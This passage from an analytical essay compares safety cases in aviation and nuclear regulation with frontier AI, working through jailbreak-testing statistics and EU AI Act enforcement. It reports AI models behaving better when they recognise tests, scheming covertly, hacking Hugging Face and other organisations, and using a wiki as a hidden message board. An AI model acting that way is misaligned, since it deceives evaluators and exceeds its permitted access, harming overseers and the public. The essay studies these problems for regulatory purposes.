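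Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE, gives a more practical reply in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He says confirmation bias is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the cases they receive. He considers the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and thinks Leveson relies on it too heavily. He also quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved hazard identification. In some companies, the safety case was the first time anyone had thought about the operations in such a structured way. This is evidence against the idea that safety cases generally discourage people from looking for hazards, though the Vectra review dealt with perceived benefits and Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped build.

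Wilkinson reasonably objects that Leveson gave no source for her claim that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". He also rejects her comparison with American nuclear submarines. One organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel, so detailed rules are practical there but not for oil platforms, which have many designs and owners.

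The remaining dispute is whether writing out an explicit argument makes the reviewer's confirmation bias worse, which a contributor to a 2014 mailing-list debate with Leveson identified as the real scientific disagreement. Leveson worries that the regulator adopts the company's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias. It is a good question, but Ladkin assumes that they don't. A better test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same hidden flaw, and show only one group the company's argument.

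Leveson's second criticism is that safety cases try to provide assurance after the design is finished. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that safety cases are always written at the end of development, but the Nimrod's came decades after the design, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that most work on frontier AI safety cases focuses on justifying a finished model's release. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, warned that late safety cases tend to become apologetic. If the analysis reveals a serious problem too late to afford a redesign, the author has a strong incentive to explain why the problem is acceptable. A developer that has already paid for a large training run would have much the same incentive.

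### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended that the MOD bring them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases". The official definition required a compelling argument that a system was safe. He wanted it to require instead "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), a standard used elsewhere in British safety law.

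The change of name reflected Haddon-Cave's view, shared by Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where further action is needed. An author who has to list what still needs fixing can report an open hazard without undermining the document's conclusion. The list would also be more useful for corrective action than a general assurance of safety.

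The MOD did not adopt the new name. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe, in almost the words that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. In other respects the manual follows him closely. It requires the people accountable for the risk to life to use the safety case to show how they manage that risk, and it reprints his list of safety case shortcomings as a warning.

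The old habits have persisted. In the manual, the authority acknowledges that safety cases are too often just stores of evidence that is not clearly connected to the claim of safety. Its audits also found that the rules and guidance poorly defined how to develop and use a robust safety case. As a result, people did not understand well how to do so, especially when the MOD was acquiring new equipment and bringing it into service.

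### Requirement, review or updating

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that BAE Systems and the MOD would have found and dealt with the fire risk, and prevented the loss, if they had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with abolishing the requirement for a safety case. Without the requirement, the MOD would probably have gone on assuming that an aircraft with 30 years' service was safe. The requirement can't fully explain the poor work, because BAE Systems started 17 months before the regulations came in, although the MOD may have expected them.

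The wording of a requirement can still make such failures more likely. If the law only requires a safety case to exist, an organisation can comply while 40% of the hazards remain open. A better rule might forbid or restrict flights until every hazard that could destroy the aircraft is resolved.

The Nimrod's safety case said that the duct was in use only during engine start. Under a duty to conform to the safety case, like the one in British offshore law, crews would have had to operate the aircraft that way, and the duct would probably have been cool when XV230 refuelled. But crews would first have had to know about the document, and conforming to it would not have supplied the missing suppression system. The value of such a duty depends on the quality of the description it enforces. The duty may also lead inspectors to ask the wrong question. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove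 rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors checked compliance with the accepted safety case and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

Regular updating would have given the MOD further chances to find the errors. In the 18 months between the completion of the safety case and the fire, a leak every fortnight would have produced nearly 40 reports that contradicted the estimate of one in a million flying hours. Somebody would have had to compare the reports with the estimate, and inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to make a similar connection when they saw boric acid on the reactor lid. But updating can't be the main remedy, because the most important statements were already false at sign-off.

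Better review would have helped most. A reviewer could have found the open hazards by reading the document, the missing suppression system by inspecting an aircraft, and the error about the duct by asking a pilot. But the Nimrod already had an independent adviser, so a law that only requires independent review could fail in the same way. Besides independence, a reviewer needs access to the system and the people who use it, the skill to challenge the argument, and the power to refuse approval.

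## What a frontier AI safety case can prove, with a worked example

A reactor operator can calculate how hot the fuel cladding would get after a pipe break, because engineers understand how metal, water and heat behave. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, so they rely mostly on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that methods such as random testing and red-teaming deliver "very low confidence". The weakness of this evidence matters for the law because a legal standard works only if somebody can prove whether a developer has met it.

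### Nuclear methods applied to AI

For an AI model, the equivalent of a design-basis accident would be a specified attack or malfunction that the safeguards must withstand, however unlikely it is. For example, a regulator might require a model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent from a chemist with 100 accounts, every published jailbreak and a month to try them. The model would pass if it stayed within a fixed limit, such as no usable instructions in 1,000 attempts. A probabilistic assessment would instead estimate how many people try each year, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often that leads to a deadly attack.

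*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Banks rely mainly on probabilities, with fixed stress tests as a backstop. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not use probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

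Touzet and colleagues also want AI regulation to combine the two, but they consider a list of design-basis accidents unworkable for current models. A general-purpose model can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can draw up a complete and stable list. Models can also find ways around a rule, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. Nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a system.

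Bloomfield and Rushby are a little more hopeful. They suggest bounding the possibilities with justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami for a power station, but accept that a list with adequate coverage may be difficult to produce for AI. A partial list still seems worth having because it would set a minimum that every model must meet, and it would mislead people only if they took a pass as proof of safety.

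Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero and that the law should demand deterministic proof. No current model can meet that standard, so they call for research into provably safe designs. But the industries they cite do not achieve zero probability. For example, a nuclear reactor that passes every design-basis analysis can still melt down in an accident that those analyses did not cover.

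Probabilistic assessment has a different problem. A nuclear analyst divides the plant into pumps, valves and cables, finds out how often each one fails, and combines the figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does not work for a neural network, which has no separate parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

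In their adapted method, an assessor goes through the model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and traces how each could lead to harm. She then places the likelihood and severity of each harm in a wide band, such as a factor of ten, and records her assumptions. Touzet and colleagues report the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it).

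Suppose, using invented figures, that the assessor thinks it 50% likely that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, she puts the probability of serious misuse at one in 100 per year, and the probability that the misuse causes mass deaths at one in 100. Multiplying these gives a one in 20,000 chance of mass deaths per year. But if each of the last two estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from one in 200 to one in two million. A range that wide would not help a court decide whether the developer had exceeded a limit of one in 100,000, though it may still help the developer decide which risk to work on first.

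Wisakanto and colleagues therefore want their estimates to inform decisions alongside other evidence and acceptance criteria. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published estimates largely measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but by itself gives little indication of how many people might be hurt. They also warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. Whoever writes a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim, and may never map the other ways harm could occur.

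### 3,000 blocked attacks

An imaginary developer claims in its safety case that its safeguards prevent users from getting help with biological weapons. Its evidence is that the safeguards blocked all 3,000 attacks made by testers it hired.

This does not show that the safeguards never fail. Safeguards that fail once in 10,000 attacks would get through 3,000 without a failure about three times in four. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all 3,000 fail is

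(1 − p)^3000.

This equals 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

After release, people make 100 real attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. At the upper bound, the number that succeed is

36,500 × 0.1% ≈ 36 per year.

The developer's tests can't rule out 36 successes a year, though the actual number may be lower, or even zero. To bring the bound down to one a year, the developer would need to test about 110,000 attacks and block every one.

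### Independence and realism

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but testers usually have a limited number of ideas and try many versions of each. Suppose the 3,000 attacks consist of 30 methods with 100 variations each, and all variations of a method succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 10%, which would allow more than 3,000 successes a year.

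Real attempts are not independent either, because once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it. There might be no successes for ten months and then dozens a day for two months, and an annual average would give little warning of this.

If two filters each missed one attack in 1,000 and their failures were independent, only one attack in a million would get past both. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers can't simply assume independence, even for conventional software whose makers built the two versions separately. An attack written in an obscure language might defeat both filters because their training data contained little of that language.

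The tests must also resemble real attacks. A tester with a two-week contract may give up on an approach that a determined attacker would pursue for a year. Developers can partly compensate by giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends. The tests could then be harder than most real attacks, but it is difficult to know whether the advantages are large enough.

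Counting blocked attacks also ignores how much effort an attack takes. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead records how many harmful requests each tester fulfils as she spends more time evading the safeguards. It then adjusts the resulting curves for measures such as banning accounts. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since safeguards that take an expert three months to defeat may deter almost everyone. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says more research is needed to estimate overall risk from the difficulty of an attack.

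### From a successful attack to 1,000 deaths

In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set a target of a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer's figure of 36 successes a year cannot be compared directly with that target, because most people who get past a filter will not kill anybody. Some are only curious, some lack a laboratory, and others will make mistakes that the model does not catch.

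To connect the two figures, the developer needs the probability that a successful attack leads to 1,000 deaths. The table shows how many independent, realistic tests the developer would need for different values of that probability, assuming 100 real attempts a day and no successful attacks in testing.

| Probability that a successful attack leads to 1,000 deaths | Tests needed to meet the target |
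|---|---|
| 1 in 365 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1.1 billion |

The developer's 3,000 tests are therefore sufficient only if it can show that fewer than one in 365 million successful attacks would lead to disaster. It can't show this by experiment, but it could ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which cybersecurity specialists saw the tasks that a model could solve and estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. Careful questioning like this is better than guessing, but no expert has the experience to distinguish one in a million from one in 365 million.

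The 95% confidence level causes a further problem. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95% confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in 20. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that it meets the target, and that if it is wrong the risk is one in 10,000 per year. The possibility of error alone then contributes

1/20 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 200,000 per year,

which is 50 times the target. For very small risks, doubts about the argument can easily matter more than the number the argument produces.

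A regulator could choose a looser target, and failing to demonstrate that a model meets the one-in-ten-million target does not mean the model is dangerous. The tests show that simple attacks rarely work, which is valuable information about the safeguards, but they provide very little of the evidence needed for a claim about mass deaths.

### A new attack

Six months after release, someone finds a new attack and the failure rate rises to 1%. At 100 attempts a day, an average of one now succeeds each day, or 365 a year.

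If the law sets a fixed limit of 0.1%, the developer is in breach. The regulator can order the developer to restrict the model without first showing that anyone has been hurt or estimating how likely that is. The main attraction of a fixed limit is that it lets the regulator act quickly. But the failure rate depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. If the new attack always works and one attempt in 100 uses it, the rate is about 1%, and if half the attempts use it a month later, the rate rises to about 50% with the same safeguards.

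The regulator could avoid this by setting a fixed list of attacks that the model must block. But the new attack would not be on the list, so the developer would remain compliant until the regulator added it. Compliance with any limit based on test results can also depend on a single result. One successful attack in the original 3,000 tests would have raised the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and a developer that wanted to pass might be tempted to classify it as a testing error.

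A regulator taking a graded, risk-informed approach would weigh the size of the increase and the remaining protections, much as the NRC does for licence changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Duration would matter a great deal, because the new attack would cause about six additional successes if the developer fixes the problem within a week and nearly 330 if the fix takes a year. The regulator might respond to the first case with closer monitoring and to the second by limiting access to vetted users.

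This seems more sensible than treating both cases alike, but the regulator still needs to know how dangerous each success is. If its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the grade could be wrong too. The wide bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend reflect this uncertainty better but are less precise. If each band covers a factor of ten, a rise from 0.1% to 1% moves the likelihood up one band.

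A duty of corrective action would require the developer to block the attack, but would not penalise the higher failure rate itself. The developer would also have to work out why 3,000 tests had missed the attack. Perhaps every tester made the whole request in one conversation, while the new attack spreads it over several accounts. The developer would then need to look for other attacks that spread requests over several accounts, test the fix and correct the safety case.

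The developer first has to notice that attacks are succeeding. A successful attack is one that the safeguards missed, so their records will not identify it. The developer needs another source, such as an audit of stored conversations or rewards for people who report weaknesses. If an audit catches half of all successes, it would find about one every 20 days at the old upper bound and one every two days after the new attack. A duty to take corrective action would therefore achieve little unless the developer also had to look for successful attacks.

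Correction also takes time, and attacks continue to succeed in the meantime. That may be acceptable if each successful attack has only a remote chance of contributing to a disaster. If a single one could cause a disaster, the regulator needs the power to suspend access before anyone knows why the attacks are succeeding.

### Models that recognise tests

So far the example assumes that the safeguards behave the same way in tests and in use. That is reasonable for a simple filter, but less reliable for a model that refuses harmful requests by its own judgement, because recent models can often distinguish tests from real use.

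*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from safety and capability tests and which came from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they think about it without prompting or act on it.

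There is some evidence that AI models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. It also cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model's covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they added such reasoning.

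Other studies found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other researchers found effects that varied in size and direction between models. Test recognition therefore doesn't make every result worthless, but a developer can't assume that its own model is unaffected.

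Vishwarupe and colleagues work through an example of what could go wrong. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety case claims that it will do so less than 10% of the time in use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognises a test, the rate in use is

5% + 20% = 25%.

The developer passes the test and still breaks the limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Blocking three million attacks instead of 3,000 would give a much smaller upper bound, but only on the failure rate in tests. To learn how that rate differs from the rate in real use, the developer has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or in conditions that the model can't distinguish from real use.

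If a model recognises that it is being tested, that weakens evidence of danger less than it weakens evidence of safety. A model that designs a working toxin during a test can design one, whether or not it knew about the test. Capability tests can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous much more easily than they can prove that it is unable to. Evidence about a model's inclinations is less clear-cut in both directions, since a model may also misbehave because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences, as Li and colleagues note.

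### Evidence from before the test

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticise AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They object to developers calling a finished model safe just because they could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers justify the safety of an aircraft engine using both test results and the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

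The main reason given for using safety cases in AI is their long history in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The York researchers conclude that AI researchers cannot appeal to that history if they leave out the methods those industries use. Leaving them out could result in "paper safety", where the document merely confirms what the developer had already decided.

As a remedy, Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with a list of hazards and record what they did about each one, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Somebody must then take responsibility for accepting whatever risk remains. In the example of the 3,000 attacks, such a record could provide evidence that the tests do not. If the developer had removed technical papers on pathogens from the training data, a successful attack might yield less useful advice and be less likely to lead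 to deaths.

The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can predict from physics and long experience what a thicker fan blade will do. AI developers are much less sure what removing a set of papers will do, so they have to test the model again. As an example of reducing a risk, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that cut measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that anti-scheming training also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. A record of careful decisions improves a safety case, but some of those decisions will rest on test results that are open to the same doubt.

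Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to be flexible and specific to its system. This is a good reason not to impose one developer's argument on another, but a weaker reason to avoid binding limits altogether, since British nuclear operators must obey limits they derive from their own safety cases.

### Who has to prove what

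A regulator can refuse permission without resolving any of these uncertainties. Buhl and colleagues' method presumes that a system is unsafe, so the regulator could refuse because the developer had not shown that successful attacks are sufficiently unlikely to cause 1,000 deaths. The regulator would not have to show that they are likely to do so. Because weak evidence then counts against the developer, the developer has a reason to pay for better research.

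This is a good answer to the claim that AI safety cases are too uncertain to have legal force, but it works only if the regulator keeps the burden of proof on the developer. At Davis-Besse, the NRC failed to keep that burden on the plant's operator.

It also makes the choice of target very important. If the law required proof that the risk was no higher than one in ten million per year, the developer in the example could not obtain permission, and probably no frontier developer could, so the safety case requirement would in effect be a ban. A legislature might want to ban some systems, but it should decide that openly, after considering the benefits people would lose. With a looser target, the regulator could respond to uncertainty by allowing a limited release, such as access for a few hundred vetted researchers, and collecting evidence from it.

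The argument is harder to apply to penalties. To fine a developer for exceeding a limit, a regulator would normally have to prove the breach. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the regulator makes 1,000 independent attacks, of which one succeeds. The measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.003% to 0.6%, so neither the developer nor the regulator can prove which side of the limit it is on. This result would justify refusing permission to release the model, but not a fine. If ten of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, the plausible range would start at about 0.5%, and the regulator could prove the breach.

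## The EU AI Act and the model report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, they also send the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, a "model report" explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Developers do not need the office's approval to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, require changes or a recall, and fine the developer.

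### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

A provider is, roughly, a developer that places a model on the EU market. RGPD's *Article 55*, a reprint of the law, begins with the duties to evaluate and to mitigate. In full, a provider of such a model must:

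- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Article 55 sets no numerical limit on risk and does not mention safety cases or model reports. Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office encourages and helps to organise. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns the duties into ten commitments on safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety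 and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore agree that a company had taken every listed step and still find that it had not mitigated the risk. A formal European standard would protect companies more, because complying with one gives them a presumption of conformity under Article 55 on the matters the standard covers.

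### The framework and the acceptance criteria

A signatory begins with a safety and security framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework must state how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For biological weapons, a model in a lower tier might be able to explain published methods, and one in a higher tier might be able to guide a novice through production. The company describes the safeguards that each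 tier requires, estimates when its models will reach the next one, and justifies why these arrangements keep the risk acceptable.

The company must allow a safety margin when it applies these criteria, because the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have drawn out its full abilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards.

The Code also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough. This avoids demanding proof that a harm is extremely unlikely, which no developer could supply from a few thousand tests. However, the AI Office may have no figure to hold the company to. The company also chooses the risk tiers and safety margin, and applies them to its own model.

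If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. Before proceeding, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If necessary, it must also withhold, restrict or recall the model. The Code therefore requires the company itself to decide, before release, whether the risks are acceptable.

The company must also check at least once a year whether it has followed its framework. It records any departures and the reasons for them, and plans remedies if it might depart again. A nuclear operator's corrective action programme handles a skipped procedure in much the same way.

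### What the model report contains

The model report normally covers one model. Its main element is a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how it decided to proceed.

Other parts of the model report describe the model, its expected uses, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards and their limitations. The company includes any available reports by outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain why the Code allowed that.

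For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let a reviewer check, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test software crashed. But if crashes spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would miss all of the spoiled ones about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

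The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, it supplies an interim report with the justification and any information about wider changes in systemic risk. People could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the detailed test results.

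A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- further training, new tools or more computing power have changed what the model can do;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
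- new developments cast doubt on the evaluations.

Evidence that a model recognises tests and behaves better in them could fall under the last of these.

If the company itself changes the model, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, their capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

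The Code asks companies to list the conditions under which their justification would fail, but does not say how precise those conditions must be. Suppose a company wrote that its justification would fail if its filter blocked fewer than 95% of dangerous requests. If the rate then fell from 99% to 90%, the company would clearly have to update the report. If it had written only that the filter must remain "effective", it could argue that 90% was still good enough.

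### The report compared with a safety case

The report has a counterpart for each of the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe.

| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the model report | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model's versions and expected uses, and the conditions that would undermine the justification | Similar |
| Objectives | The company's own risk tiers and other criteria, which it sets out in its framework | Usually levels of capability, not probabilities of harm |
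| Arguments | The detailed justification | The Code prescribes no structure |
| Evidence | Evaluation results, random samples and outside reports | The Code sets minimum contents |

A company could meet the Code's requirements by writing a good safety case. It could also submit 100 pages of test results and a few paragraphs of justification that barely refer to them. British military auditors found a similar fault in aircraft safety cases that only compiled evidence. A justification of that kind might not count as "detailed", but it would be up to the AI Office to object, usually after the model was already on the market.

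In some respects the Code guards against the confirmation bias that Leveson criticised, by encouraging a company's staff to look for danger. The company has to develop scenarios of how harm could occur, describe the limitations of its safeguards, and say what would prove its justification wrong.

### What the report binds a provider to

Companies that sign the Code commit to submitting the report. This is not a general legal duty, because signing is voluntary. A signatory that failed to submit the report would break its commitment, and the Commission would then have good reason to ask how it was complying with Article 55.

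A company does not need the AI Office to accept its model report before it releases a model. It can deliver the report on the day of release, which would make little sense if the AI Office had to approve the report first. A British oil platform, by contrast, cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

Providers also have no general duty to conform to the report. A provider whose filter falls from 99% to 90% does not break the law merely because its report gave the higher figure, but it does breach Article 55 if it fails to assess and mitigate the resulting risk. The report can help to prove that failure. If the provider had written that anything below 95% would be unacceptable and then did nothing at 90%, the Commission could cite that statement as evidence.

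Article 93 of the AI Act provides one way to make a provider's promises binding. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by a formal decision. A promise to keep the filter above 95% could then become an enforceable limit. This seems a sensible way to create a duty to conform, because the Commission chooses the promises that matter and the rest of the report can remain candid.

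A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has the same duties under Article 55. It does not have to use the Code's report format or deadlines, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, while a signatory can start from the Code's agreed list. That assessment covers how the provider shows compliance, and Article 55 does not require the provider to wait for the result before releasing a model.

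### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Power | Article | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Investigation |
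| Evaluate the model | 92 | Investigation |
| Request mitigation measures | 93 | Correction |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Correction |
| Impose a fine | 101 | Punishment |

A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The request also includes a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. As adopted in 2024, Article 92 also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

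Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but that provision does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provision on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition. Read literally, it could let the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it would need to request a mitigation such as a better filter. A court would probably resist that reading, because every measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

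Although the Commission "requests" these measures, the 2024 text of Article 101 lets it fine a provider for failing to comply with a request, as well as for breaching the Act or refusing access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

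In the 2024 text, a fine also requires intention or negligence, but Article 93 does not impose this condition on corrective measures. If someone defeats a well-tested filter with a method that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the Commission could restrict the model without being able to fine the provider. A recall might cost the provider far more than a fine, but its purpose is to remove the danger. Treating fines and corrective measures differently suits AI well, because proving fault is often harder than showing that a safeguard no longer works.

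Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. This gives companies another reason to sign a code, although breaking a commitment could presumably count against them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office was about to gain 38 staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

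The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

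In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. These topics match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing the same ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to the hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient.

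Incident reporting has been uneven. Over several weeks, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki, using it as a message board. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, which was under examination in September, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another incident involving RubyGems, a software package distribution service.

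Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act itself is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

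The Code requires signatories to submit a final report on an incident, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make signatories less afraid that candour will hurt them in court, but it does not stop a claimant from using the facts.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The published accounts, the latest of which is Mätzler's of 2 December, describe only information requests and contacts with companies, and mention no fine, recall or binding commitment under these powers. The EU tested Anthropic's Mythos model after months of delay following US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI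 rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* It is unclear whether this was a formal Article 92 evaluation.

Four months of questions is unsurprising for a new regulator that needs evidence before it can justify a recall, but it means nobody yet knows how well the corrective powers work. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office's staff of about 125 is far too small.

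### Models in training and models used only inside a company

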